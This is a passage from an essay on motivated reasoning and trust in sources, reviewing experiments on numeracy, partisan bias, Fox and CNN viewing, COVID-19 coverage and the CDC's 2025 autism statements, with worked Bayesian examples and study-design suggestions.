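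Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, tested 1,000 Americans and also failed to find that numeracy increased the effect of politics. They found that numeracy helped people more when the numbers agreed with their earlier beliefs. This happened with skin cream as well as guns, and hardly anyone has a political identity to defend about skin cream, so the result would support the idea that surprise, not party loyalty, makes people check their arithmetic. However, numerate people in this study did worse than others on two of the four versions of the problem, which is so odd that I would not rely on the study to settle the matter.

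Yu and Opfer also drew the same numbers as shaded lines of equal length, and 56% of people got the answer right, compared with 43% of those who saw a table. The lines helped about equally whether the numbers were about guns or skin cream. Much of the difficulty is therefore ordinary trouble with fractions, so a researcher studying political bias should make the arithmetic easier.

The effect of politics does not show up on every subject. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of problem about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Among 1,114 people, Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on every version, even though the parties disagreed about the pandemic.

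People probably misread data somewhat more often when they dislike the right answer, at least on some subjects. But the best test of the more famous claim, that people who are good with numbers are the most biased, did not support it, so a new study can't safely assume it.

### Why disagreement can grow with knowledge

The numeracy experiment was partly an attempt to explain an earlier survey. In 2012, Kahan, Peters and five other researchers reported that Americans who knew more about science and numbers were more divided over climate change than other people, though no more worried on average. Greater knowledge went with more worry among egalitarian communitarians and less worry among hierarchical individualists. Kahan and colleagues cite this as evidence that people use their abilities to defend their group's position.

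The survey alone cannot show motivated reasoning. People who know a lot about science probably also follow the news more closely and, as Zaller's theory predicts, hear more from the leaders and outlets they trust. If Ruth and Carl each learn a great deal from different sources, their opinions will move apart even if both assess everything they hear fairly. The numeracy experiment was supposed to show that able people also handle the same evidence in a more biased way. Because that result has failed to replicate, the survey is now much weaker evidence of motivated reasoning, although the disagreement it found is real.

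Researchers have had a similar dispute about evolution. In 2015, the psychologist Gervais reported that University of Kentucky students who did better on the cognitive reflection test were more likely to accept evolution. The test consists of problems with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Gervais argued that even children tend to see living things as made for a purpose, and that accepting evolution, like solving these problems, takes a willingness to question a first impression.

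Kahan replied on the Cultural Cognition Project blog that, as in his earlier study, scientific ability is correlated with belief in evolution only among less religious people. He argues that if reflection simply helped people see that evolution is true, it should help religious people as well.

This reply is good evidence against a simple version of Gervais's idea, but it may miss part of the effect. Gervais had earlier found that people who think more analytically tend to be less religious. If reflection makes some people give up their religion and then accept evolution, comparing only equally religious people will hide this. Religious people who reflect a lot may also have met better arguments for their own view. Neither researcher randomly assigned people to reflect more, so these correlations can't show whether reflection helps people follow the evidence or find better excuses for what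 they already believe.

### A message that carries no information

The economist Michael Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, found a way to stop people's earlier beliefs from affecting the result. Suppose he asks Ruth and Carl how much the Earth has warmed since 1900. Each gives a figure they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. Ruth says 1.2 degrees and Carl says 0.6. Each then receives a message saying that the true answer is higher, or lower, than their figure. The message comes from either a source that always tells the truth or one that always lies, and they have to say how likely it is that the truthful source sent it.

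Carl thinks there is a 50% chance that the warming was more than 0.6 degrees. From his point of view,

- Pr("higher" | truthful source) = Pr(the answer is higher) = 0.5
- Pr("higher" | lying source) = Pr(the answer is lower) = 0.5

The likelihood ratio is 1, so Carl learns nothing about the source from the message, whether it is "higher" or "lower". He should give both messages the same rating, and so should Ruth, although she began with a very different belief. If Carl finds "lower" more credible and Ruth finds "higher" more credible, their earlier beliefs about the climate don't justify the difference.

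Thaler found that people rated messages as more credible when the messages favoured their own party's view on immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws. This is better evidence of motivated reasoning than experiments that vary a study's result, because changing the result changes both how well it fits people's beliefs and how much they like it.

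The test depends on people giving a figure that they think the answer is equally likely to be above or below. Suppose Ruth says 1.2 degrees but thinks there is a 60% chance that the answer is higher. If the two sources are equally likely, she should give "higher" a 60% chance of being true and "lower" a 40% chance, and this 20-point gap would look like bias. The researcher can ask her how likely the answer is to be above her figure, and let her revise it if she doesn't say 50%. The researcher can also include questions with no political meaning, because people who are merely bad at choosing the middle of their beliefs should make similar mistakes there.

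Unlike real news outlets, Thaler's sources also either always lie or always tell the truth. The test can therefore show that people are biased, but not how much of their everyday trust in the news is due to bias.

### What distrust alone can produce

A different approach is to work out what an unbiased but distrustful person would do, and look for behaviour that doesn't fit. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, provide a mathematical model of such a person. When a source explains how its reports come about, she thinks the explanation may be wrong and has an alternative in mind. She mixes the two and then applies Bayes' theorem. Write τ for her trust in the source's explanation, from 0 to 1. For her, the probability of a report is

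τ × (its probability on the source's explanation) + (1 − τ) × (its probability on her alternative).

Suppose a laboratory tests a sack of maize for a toxin. It says that its test comes out positive for 80% of contaminated sacks and 20% of clean ones. Ruth thinks this sack has a 50% chance of being contaminated. If she trusts the laboratory completely, a positive result should raise her estimate to 80%. Now suppose that she trusts it only half (τ = 0.5), and that her alternative is a broken machine that gives positive results at random half the time. The probabilities become

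- contaminated: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65
- clean: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35

and she should go only to 65%. A researcher who expected 80% might think that she was clinging to her old opinion, but she is only allowing for a broken machine.

Noor and Yang show that distrust can be distinguished from many kinds of bias because distrustful people react less to a rarer report, even when its likelihood ratio is the same. Suppose another test is positive for only 8% of contaminated sacks and 2% of clean ones. The likelihood ratio is still 4, so someone who trusts the laboratory should again become 80% sure that the sack is contaminated after a positive result. But Ruth, with the same half-trust and the same alternative, should become only about 53% sure. If the laboratory is right about the test, a positive result was very unlikely whatever was in the sack, so she suspects the machine when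 she sees one. Most other models of biased updating predict the same reaction to both tests because they use only the ratio. A researcher can therefore keep the ratio the same, make the report rarer, and see whether people react less. Noor and Yang cite a 2026 experiment by Saeed in which people did react less, on average.

Suppose the laboratory tosses a coin to decide which of two tests to use, and doesn't tell Carl which it used. Under the model, his estimate after a positive result should lie between the two estimates he would have made if he had known which test was used. If it lies outside that range, the kind of distrust the model describes can't be the reason.

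Distrust can also make people with strong opinions more confident. Suppose a source is right 90% of the time, but Ruth half-trusts it, treating its reports as right only 70% of the time. She considers 100 claims that she thinks are each 90% likely to be true, and 90 of them are true. About 82 of the source's reports will agree with her and 18 won't. Each report that agrees raises her confidence to 95%, and each that disagrees lowers it to 79%. Her average confidence rises to about 93%, whereas with full trust it would have stayed at 90%.

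It is harder to explain through distrust why people with opposite opinions both become more certain after seeing the same evidence. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty mixed evidence on whether it deters crime, and both sides became more convinced of their views. Noor and Yang show that if everyone had the same degree of trust and the same alternative in mind, the evidence would have moved both sides in the same direction.

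But suppose that each side thinks unreliable studies usually favour the other. A reliable study finds that the death penalty deters crime with probability 0.8 if it does and 0.2 if it doesn't. Carl thinks there is a 70% chance that it does. He half-trusts the studies, and thinks that an unreliable one would find deterrence only 20% of the time, whatever the truth. For him, the chance that a study finds deterrence is 0.5 if the death penalty deters crime and 0.2 if it doesn't. If one study finds deterrence and another does not, the likelihood ratio is

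(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 1.6,

and he should go from 70% to about 78%. Ruth thinks there is a 30% chance, and that unreliable studies find deterrence 80% of the time. She should drop to about 22%.

A researcher can check this explanation by asking people, before they see any evidence, which result an unreliable study would be more likely to report. If Ruth and Carl give the same answer and are equally trusting, but their views still diverge, something other than distrust is affecting them. If they give opposite answers, distrust might explain everything, although the model doesn't cover where their suspicions came from. Carl may have learned from experience that such studies are slanted, or he may have decided they were because he disliked their results.

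Distrust could affect Thaler's test too. Carl may not believe the researcher picks the source fairly. If he thinks she exaggerates global warming, he will find the message "lower" more credible, since she would have no reason to invent it. This might explain Carl's ratings, but distrust would explain Ruth's only if she suspected the same researcher of playing global warming down. The researcher can ask both of them whether they believed the instructions.

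### Whether both camps are biased

The experiments have not found a clear difference in bias between left and right. In the original numeracy experiment, numeracy improved liberal Democrats' accuracy by 21 points more when they liked the right answer than when they didn't. The difference was 18 points for conservative Republicans. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference between the two groups in either direction. In the larger replication, numeracy did not increase bias in either group. Cohen's conservative students followed their party slightly more than his liberal students did.

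*Ideology, Motivated Reasoning, and Cognitive Reflection* (Kahan, 2013) tested the common idea that conservatives are especially prone to motivated reasoning. Participants took the cognitive reflection test and then judged whether it was a good measure of open-mindedness. Before judging it, some read that people who accept climate change do better on the test, and others read that people who reject it do better. Both liberals and conservatives thought more highly of the test when they read that their own side did better, and Kahan found no sign that conservatives were distinctively biased or unreflective. Druckman and McGrath's objection applies here too. If Carl already thinks that people who accept climate change are closed-minded, he has some reason to doubt a test of open-mindedness on which they do well.

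## Following people when their media source changes

Most experiments so far have lasted a few minutes and used sources that participants had no long history with. If someone has listened to the same radio host for fifteen years, researchers can learn little from their reaction to a single article about how all that listening has affected them.

Surveys of an outlet's audience don't settle the question either. CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) cites a poll about eight false statements on COVID-19. Of the people who trusted Fox News, the conservative American cable channel, 36% believed or were unsure about at least four of them. Fox may have misled these people, or they may have preferred Fox because they already believed such things. A researcher can separate these explanations by moving people to another outlet or waiting for their usual source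 to change its position.

### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

In September 2020, two months before a presidential election, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid Fox viewers to watch CNN. They published the experiment in 2025 as *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. They told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little of CNN or MSNBC, its more liberal rivals. After asking people in these households whether they would watch CNN for money, and at which hours, they randomly divided the willing people into two groups, so the groups did not differ in how open they were to trying CNN.

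Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that 304 of the 763 participants were offered $15 an hour to watch CNN for four weeks, and the other 459 formed the control group. To earn the money, people had to pass short quizzes about the programmes. They got 12.4 of 15 questions right on average, so most were clearly watching. They averaged 5.8 hours of CNN a week. Before the experiment, participants had watched about 14 hours of Fox a week.

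The table shows how the CNN group differed from the control group afterwards. The figures come from Yglesias's *What if Fox News viewers watch CNN?* and from *Yale Alumni Magazine*.

| Belief or opinion | Difference in the CNN group (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| People suffer from long COVID | +5 |
| Other countries controlled the virus better than the US | +6 |
| Supports voting by mail | +7 |
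| Joe Biden would end police funding | −6 |
| Biden's supporters are happy when police officers get shot | −10 |
| Activists will shoot many more police officers if Biden wins | −13 |

These are fairly large effects for one month of television, but the CNN group remained very conservative. Yglesias points out that 46% of them still believed that Biden's supporters were happy about police shootings, and only 24% supported voting by mail. Their ratings of Donald Trump fell by about 3 points on what is usually a 0 to 100 scale, and Broockman and Kalla found no effect on how they voted.

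If people were only expressing their identity, we would not expect these results, because the answers that suited a Republican had not changed. Deference to a favoured source does not fully fit the results either. The CNN group had heard Trump attack CNN for years, and they learned from it without coming to like it any more. They may have judged each report on its merits, or thought that even a biased channel would not invent the number of infections in other countries.

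*When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that participants' views on climate change, race and policing hardly moved. Such views may be harder to change, or CNN may just have said little about the climate that month. PoliSciData's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the published paper, reports that attitudes became more moderate on the subjects CNN covered.

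The effects in the table come from a survey that began three days after the payments stopped. About two months later, most people had gone back to Fox and, Lempinen reports, to their old opinions, but Kalla calls the later data inconclusive. Few people had dropped out (727 of the 763 answered the November survey), but by then the election had taken place and both groups had heard weeks of claims about fraud. If the new opinions did fade, a source probably affects people's beliefs only while they keep hearing it. That would fit deference better than understanding, since someone who has understood a good argument should be able to remember it without watching the channel.

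### What an outlet leaves out

Fox and CNN covered different events that September. According to Broockman and Kalla's word counts, quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, CNN devoted 21,244 words to Trump's failures to protect people from COVID-19, and Fox devoted 2,086. On how severe the disease was, CNN used 10,251 words and Fox 709. CNN was selective too. In an interview quoted by CJR, Kalla said Fox gave about 15 times as much coverage as CNN to the Abraham Accords, the agreements between Israel and Arab states that Trump's government had helped negotiate.

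Broockman and Kalla call this partisan coverage filtering. It can shape what an outlet's audience believes even if everything the outlet broadcasts is true and the audience reasons soundly about what it hears.

The likelihood ratio shows why silence can mislead. Suppose Carl wonders whether a politician he likes has made a serious mistake, and gives it a 50% chance. His radio host hasn't mentioned one. Carl thinks the host would report such a mistake 80% of the time, and would never make one up. The host's silence therefore has a probability of 0.2 if there was a mistake and 1 if there wasn't, and Carl should lower his estimate to

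0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 17%.

If the host would report such mistakes only 10% of the time, the silence is very weak evidence, and Carl should move his estimate only to 47%. In that case, his arithmetic was correct, but he overestimated how often the host reports such mistakes.

The CNN group seems to have corrected an error of this kind. They became about 0.2 standard deviations less likely to agree that Fox would discuss it if Trump did something bad. They were also more likely to know about the journalist Bob Woodward's revelation, during the experiment, that Trump had known early on how deadly the virus was.

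Selective coverage makes the four explanations harder to tell apart. Carl may give good evidence for a belief and so pass a test of understanding, even though he has heard only the evidence his host chose to mention. A researcher should therefore ask people which facts they have heard, including some inconvenient for each side, and what they conclude from them.

### What a change of channel cannot show

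When people switch from Fox to CNN, they get a new source and new evidence, and they also hear less of the old source. Truth or Fiction notes that nobody told the CNN group to stop watching Fox, and that some of them could have recorded it for later. The effects might come from what CNN reported or from hearing less of Fox's hosts. A researcher could separate these by adding two groups, one paid to watch CNN as well as their usual Fox programmes and the other paid to watch sport when they would normally watch Fox. If the sport group also changed their minds, CNN's evidence could not explain that change.

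A researcher could separate the effect of CNN's evidence from the effect of its authority by editing its programmes. One version would report that infections were higher in America and show the figures for each country, and another would make the same claim without the figures. If the two versions changed beliefs equally, viewers would not have needed the figures to accept the claim.

The participants were also unusual. They were 54 years old on average, 95% were white, 92% were Republicans, and all of them were willing to watch a channel they disliked if they were paid. Most Americans do not watch this much partisan news. In another study by Broockman and Kalla, which PoliSciData also summarises, about one in seven Americans watched more than eight hours of partisan television a month, and few committed partisans also watched the other side's channels.

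The experiment also doesn't show whether CNN's regular viewers would react to Fox in the same way. Broockman and Kalla had enough money to test only one direction, and they chose Fox viewers because they wanted to know whether partisan news hides a president's mistakes from his supporters. They say that under a Democratic president they would have paid CNN viewers to watch Fox. Researchers should run that version before anyone draws conclusions about conservatives in particular.

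### Where Fox sits in the channel list

Paying people is expensive, and only volunteers take part. A natural experiment avoids both problems by using a real event that changes one group's situation and not another's for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. *The safest time to fly*, a study of how Fox affected travel in the pandemic, describes one that researchers have often used. After Fox News started in 1996, local cable companies added it to their packages, usually in place of another channel to change the list as little as possible. Fox therefore got a low channel number in some places and a high one in others. People who flick through the channels from the beginning reach low-numbered channels sooner and watch them more.

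Suppose that in towns where Fox has a low number, the average household watches it for 30 minutes more each week, and 0.3 fewer people per 100 get vaccinated. If the number affects vaccination only through viewing, the effect of one extra hour is

−0.3 / 0.5 = −0.6 people per 100.

Pinna, Picard and Goessmann (2022), in *Cable news and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, applied this method to about 2,750 American counties. In May and June 2021, an extra hour of Fox a week for the average household led to 0.35 to 0.76 fewer completed vaccinations per 100 people each week. Over eight weeks that would be about 3 to 6 fewer per 100 people, which seems a large effect for one extra hour of television a week. The true effect may be smaller, or the channel number may be related to something else about these counties.

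Pinna and colleagues still found the effect after adjusting for how counties had voted and for their health services. However, *A population level study on the determinants of COVID-19 vaccination rates*, which covered a longer period and adjusted for votes in the 2020 election, found no consistent relationship between cable news and vaccination. Adjusting for those votes could remove political differences between counties, but if Fox influenced how people voted in 2020, it would also remove part of Fox's effect on vaccination.

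This method can't easily separate the effects of recent coverage from those of older coverage. A channel's number rarely changes, so people in a town where Fox has a low number have probably watched more of it for years. They might have refused the COVID-19 vaccine because of what Fox said about it in 2021, or because years of watching Fox had made them suspicious of scientists. Pinna and colleagues tried to rule out the second possibility by showing that Fox had no effect on flu vaccination before the pandemic. But their flu figures came from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, and Fox had no clear effect on COVID-19 vaccination in that age group either. The flu estimates were also so imprecise that Fox could have raised or lowered flu vaccination by well over 10 percentage points.

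The study found no effect of CNN or MSNBC, but this is weak evidence that they had none. Their channel numbers barely predicted how much people watched them, so the method could hardly have detected an effect. These results therefore don't allow a comparison of conservative and liberal channels.

### Two hosts on the same channel

Early in 2020, two Fox News hosts with similar politics disagreed about COVID-19. Tucker Carlson warned from late January that the virus was a serious threat. Sean Hannity hardly mentioned it in February, then played it down and accused Democrats of using it against Trump. By mid-March he had come round to Carlson's view. Their programmes aired back to back on the same evenings and were the two most popular on American cable news. Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues compared the two audiences in *Opinions as Facts* (2022).

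This comparison addresses the weakness of the channel numbers. Both audiences had watched Fox for years and heard the same attacks on scientists and Democrats, so a general distrust of science could not easily explain why one audience reacted to the virus sooner.

To check that the programmes had been alike, Bursztyn and colleagues first compared the topics and language of the 2019 transcripts. Hannity's show resembled Carlson's about as closely as it resembled any other evening programme on Fox or MSNBC. They then paid people to read each 2020 transcript that mentioned the virus and judge whether it suggested that many Americans would die or fall seriously ill. For almost the whole period, Carlson's programmes scored higher than those of his colleagues, and Hannity's scored lower.

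In April, the researchers asked 1,045 Republican Fox viewers aged 55 or over when they had first changed their behaviour because of the virus, for example by washing their hands more often. Hannity's viewers reported changing four or five days later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's viewers three or four days earlier. People may misremember such dates, and more cautious people may have chosen to watch Carlson.

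The researchers therefore compared deaths in counties where Hannity was relatively popular with deaths in counties where Carlson was, adjusting for age, income, health care and politics. A one-standard-deviation increase in Hannity's viewership relative to Carlson's was associated with 4% more deaths by 28 March and 9% more by 11 April.

They also used a natural experiment based on when people watch television. Where many people happen to watch during Hannity's hour and Fox is popular, more of them will end up watching Hannity, even if they don't particularly like him. To predict his audience, the researchers multiplied Fox's share of viewers at other times by the share of televisions that were on during his hour, excluding those tuned to Fox. This method gave much larger estimates of 26% more deaths by 28 March and 33% more by 11 April. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that it gives more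 weight to counties with older people. I would rely more on the direction of the effect than on its size, because the two methods' estimates differ so much and the 33% estimate could fairly easily be due to chance.

The timing is more convincing. The difference between the two hosts was greatest in mid-February. The difference in their viewers' behaviour peaked around the beginning of March, the effect on cases about two weeks later, and the effect on deaths about two weeks after that. A lasting difference between the counties would not normally appear and fade in this order.

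Viewers therefore probably believed what their host told them, even when their health depended on it. Carlson gave arguments as well as conclusions, so his viewers may have been responding to his reasons. But early in the pandemic few viewers could check an argument about a new virus, and they had to trust whichever host they watched for the facts.

Viewers on both sides also expect to learn facts from such hosts. In another experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues let 1,000 people watch one clip before guessing a statistic, such as the unemployment rate on some past date. About 75% of Fox viewers and 60% of MSNBC viewers chose a commentator's show over a straight news programme. Raising the prize for a correct guess from $10 to $100 made no difference, although the news programmes were more likely to have covered the statistic.

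Carlson later became a strong critic of the COVID-19 vaccines. A researcher who had followed the same viewers from 2020 to 2021 could have seen whether those who took precautions early because of him also refused the vaccine because of him. An understanding of the evidence could hardly explain why people followed him both when he encouraged protection against the virus and when he discouraged it.

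### Showing people Trump's support for vaccines

The other kind of test leaves people with their usual source and changes what the source says. By October 2021, 91% of Democrats but only 62% of Republicans had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Trump had recommended the vaccines in interviews on Fox but had done little to publicise this since leaving office. For *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023), Larsen, Ryan and colleagues cut these interviews into a 27-second advertisement and spent almost $100,000 showing it on YouTube.

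The researchers chose counties where Trump was popular and vaccination was low, and randomly selected 1,014 of them to receive the advertisement. It reached about 6 million people, often playing just before clips from Fox's own hosts. They then counted vaccinations in official records, so the result does not depend on people's own reports.

The average county that received the advertisement recorded 103 more vaccinations than it otherwise would have, or about 104,000 in total. That is roughly one vaccination for each dollar spent. But the standard error was 79, so the 95% confidence interval runs from

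103 − 1.96 × 79 ≈ −52 to 103 + 1.96 × 79 ≈ 258.

The advertisement may have worked very well, had no effect, or slightly reduced vaccination. Larsen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.097, which is the probability of a result at least this large if the advertisement did nothing. They counted only increases because they reasoned that an appeal from Trump could only help among the people still unvaccinated, who were mostly Republican. I am not sure this assumption is safe, because *Endorsements vs. information* found that Trump's endorsement pushed some people away from vaccination. If we count results in both directions, the p-value is about 0.19. The effect was also weaker when the researchers measured the share of people vaccinated and gave larger counties more weight.

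Even a precise result would not have shown why people responded. The control counties saw no advertisement, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of hearing Trump from the effect of a reminder. Showing a third set of counties an unknown doctor saying the same words would have helped separate the two. The researchers had only county totals, so they could not tell whether the extra vaccinations were among Trump's supporters. The effect seemed larger in counties where he was somewhat less popular. Perhaps his most committed supporters were harder to persuade, or perhaps other people in those counties responded.

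If Trump's supporters did respond to his recommendation, they may have been rational to do so. Many of his allies opposed the vaccines, so his recommendation deserved extra weight, as the radio host's change of mind about the weedkiller did.

### When the government changes its position

In 2025 the US government reversed its position on two health questions. On 22 September, Trump warned pregnant women that acetaminophen (paracetamol), the painkiller in Tylenol, could cause autism in their children. No new research had shown that it does. In November, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, replaced the statement on its website that vaccines do not cause autism with one that studies had not ruled out the possibility. Medical associations such as the American Academy of Pediatrics continued to say that vaccines do not cause autism.

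These reversals are useful because an official source and most other experts came to disagree. The table shows how someone who believed the CDC's old statement can be expected to respond to the change.

| The person relied on | Belief that vaccines do not cause autism | Trust in the CDC |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | Stays, unless the CDC presents good new evidence | Falls |
| Experts in general | Stays while most experts agree | Falls |
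| The CDC in particular | Weakens | Stays |
| What their party thinks | Weakens if their party supports the change | Rises or falls with their party's view of it |

The first two rows look the same, so a researcher would also have to ask people what the evidence is. Someone in the third row may also move to the second. Ruth may have followed the CDC for years only because she thought it passed on what doctors believed. When she hears that the doctors disagree, she stops following it. A person who abandons a source after it reverses itself may therefore have deferred to it completely until then.

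KFF surveyed 1,334 adults on the acetaminophen claim between 23 and 29 September, starting the day after Trump's announcement. Axios' *Most Americans unsure about Trump Tylenol warning* (2025) reports that 77% had heard the claim by then. Only 4% called it definitely true, while 35% called it definitely false. The rest split equally between "probably true" and "probably false", according to KFF's *Poll* (2025).

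OPB's *59% of Americans disapprove of RFK Jr.’s moves as health secretary* (2025) reports that in the same survey, 56% of Republicans called the claim definitely or probably true, while 59% of Democrats called it definitely false. Most of these Republicans must have answered "probably". Even if everyone who chose "definitely true" was a Republican, they would be only one Republican in eight, assuming about a third of adults are Republicans. Many people had first heard of the idea that week, so some of the "probably" answers may have been little more than guesses.

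The survey does not show that Trump changed anyone's mind, because it has no earlier answers from the same people. Some Republicans may already have been suspicious of drugs in pregnancy. Others may have trusted Trump, or assumed that government doctors had found something. Some Democrats were probably following doctors, but others may have rejected the claim because Trump had made it. The lack of research showing that acetaminophen causes autism is a good reason to doubt the claim, but someone who knew only this might have chosen "probably false".

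A researcher could test both parties in the same way by randomly varying whether the question mentions Trump. If mentioning him makes Republicans accept the claim more often and Democrats reject it more firmly, both are using him as a guide.

### Whether trust changed instead

Trust in scientists as a group hardly changed after the September announcement. The table shows the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's interest, from *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026). The latest survey took place in October 2025, between the two reversals.

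| Survey | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 91% | 85% |
| December 2021 | 90% | 63% |
| October 2024 | 88% | 66% |
| October 2025 | 90% | 65% |

The changes in the last year are within the margin of error, but KFF reported in October 2025 that trust in the CDC's information on vaccines had reached a new low. The acetaminophen announcement may have contributed, but the government had also replaced the CDC's vaccine advisers in June and dismissed its director in August. People evidently don't treat "scientists" and "the CDC" as the same source, so a survey that covers only one can miss a change in trust in the other.

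Democrats' opinions show this too. The share who said that the US was losing ground to other countries in science rose by 28 percentage points between 2023 and 2025, while their confidence in scientists stayed high. Among Republicans, the share fell by 12 points. Democrats became more pessimistic and Republicans more optimistic after the presidency changed hands, although Democrats could also point to large cuts in research.

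Beliefs about vaccines have shifted less than one might expect after such a public reversal. In the Harvard poll, the share of Americans who called childhood vaccines very safe fell by six points in a year. The CDC's new page, the arguments of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., or something else that year might have caused the fall. Most people did not abandon the vaccines when the government expressed doubts. They may have understood the evidence, or they may have trusted their own doctor more than the CDC.

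To find out whom people follow when the CDC and medical associations disagree, a researcher should first ask them what they think each recommends, because many parents may not know about the disagreement. She could then tell one group what the CDC says, another what the paediatricians say, and a third both, and ask everyone how likely they think it is that vaccines cause autism. The third group's answers are the most informative. If they match the answers of people who read only the paediatricians' view, then hearing the CDC's view as well has little effect. She should also ask whether they would vaccinate a child, because people may doubt a vaccine and still follow their doctor's advice.

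### Which changed first

Republicans' confidence in scientists fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021, and many of them also came to reject what scientists said about masks and vaccines. They may have rejected the advice because they no longer trusted scientists, or stopped trusting scientists because they disliked the advice. Polls that survey different people each time can't distinguish between these explanations, and some of the fall may come from people joining or leaving the party.

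A panel survey, which asks the same people the same questions several times, can do better. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz used panels to study elections. In the American election of 2000, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security contributions in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed it. During the campaign, people's opinion of the plan became more closely related to which candidate they supported. Lenz compared their answers with what the same people had thought earlier, and found that they had mostly kept their candidate and changed their opinion of the plan to match his. Without the earlier answers, it would have looked as if the plan was winning votes for Bush.

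The same method works for trust and belief. Suppose 1,000 people answer a survey before the CDC changes its page and again three months later. The table gives two invented outcomes. In one, 100 people who trust the CDC come to believe that vaccines cause autism. In the other, nobody changes their belief, but 220 people who reject the link stop trusting the CDC and 40 who accept the link start trusting the CDC.

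| | Before | After, if belief follows trust | After, if trust follows belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who trust the CDC | 600 | 600 | 420 |
| Of these, believe in a link | 100 (17%) | 200 (33%) | 140 (33%) |
| People who distrust the CDC | 400 | 400 | 580 |
| Of these, believe in a link | 200 (50%) | 200 (50%) | 160 (28%) |

In both cases, the share of believers among people who trust the CDC doubles from 17% to 33%. The CDC persuaded nobody in the second case, but a newspaper could report either result as evidence that the CDC had persuaded its followers.

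In this example, two separate polls would be enough to tell the two cases apart, because the total number of believers rises only in the first. In practice, both changes may happen at once, and some people may move in the opposite direction. The researcher should therefore sort people by their answers in the first survey. In the first case, 20% of those who trusted the CDC and rejected the link come to believe in it, and none of those who distrusted the CDC do. In the second, among those who trusted the CDC, 44% of those who rejected the link stop trusting the CDC, and none of those who believed in the link do.

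People in a panel sometimes tick a different box without having changed their mind, and this can be mistaken for a real change. Asking several questions on each subject, and surveying people twice before the event, helps to show how much their answers vary anyway. A long gap between surveys can also hide which change came first. If Ruth stops trusting the CDC on Monday and starts to wonder about vaccines on Friday, two surveys three months apart will record both changes together.

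A third influence could also change both trust in a source and belief in a claim. Carl's radio host might praise the CDC and warn about vaccines in the same week. Carl might then come to trust the CDC and fear vaccines, though neither change caused the other. In every survey, the researcher should ask what people watch and listen to, and check whether those who never heard the host changed in the same way.

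Media sources don't announce a reversal in time for a researcher to recruit a panel, so she needs people who are already answering surveys. Pew Research Center's confidence figures come from a standing panel, whose members answer surveys repeatedly. If a panel like this were asked every few months about vaccines, the climate and genetically modified food, and about trust in each media source, the researcher would already have a measurement from before a source changed its position.

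## Judging whether people's trust is well placed

Suppose a researcher finds that Carl believes whatever his radio host says about vaccines, and Ruth believes whatever her doctor says. This explains both beliefs but doesn't show that either is unreasonable, because nearly everyone takes scientific claims on trust. The researcher still has to find out whether Carl and Ruth have good reasons to trust these sources.

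Hardwig thought that a layperson's trust in an expert is at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, tries to show that it need not be. He asks how a novice can choose between two supposed experts who contradict each other. She can't use her own opinions on the subject, because she has none or doesn't trust them. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that she might use instead:

1. the experts' arguments, and how well each answers the other
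2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what qualified judges think of them, including their degrees and other credentials
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that anyone with a high school education and access to the web can use evidence of this kind. She proposes that laypeople ask whether a speaker has the relevant expertise, is honest, and responds when other researchers object. She ranks laypeople lowest in expertise, followed by scientists with doctorates in other fields, people who publish research in the field, and the field's leaders.

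Anderson counts a check as easy only if the answer appears in the first few results of a simple web search, or in prominent links from them. She tried this on global warming. Through Wikipedia, she found a review of research papers in which 75% endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. She also found a survey in which 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change said that human activity contributes significantly to warming.

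### Checking the experts on evolution

Carl owns a book against evolution by an author with a doctorate. Suppose he spends an evening comparing this author with a palaeontologist.

Carl starts with their arguments. The author says that nobody has found a fossil intermediate between two species. In one of Anderson's examples, a palaeontologist answers this claim with a series of fossil whales, whose hind legs gradually disappear and whose nostrils move from the front of the head to the top. If the author just repeats that there are no such fossils, Carl can see, without knowing anything about whales, that the author hasn't answered the palaeontologist. But if the author replies that two of these animals were reptiles, Carl can't tell from the exchange alone that this is wrong.

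Next, Carl looks at what other scientists think. Most biologists accept evolution, but he also finds a list of a thousand people with doctorates who doubt it. He should check who they are. Anderson describes a petition against the theory of global warming with 31,072 signatures, of which only 3,697 came from people claiming degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher, and six people who said they would no longer sign.

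He should also ask whether the thousand people reached their views independently. Write *p* for a claim, X for one expert's assertion of it and Y for a second expert's. The likelihood ratio for hearing both is

[Pr(X | *p*) / Pr(X | not *p*)] × [Pr(Y | X and *p*) / Pr(Y | X and not *p*)].

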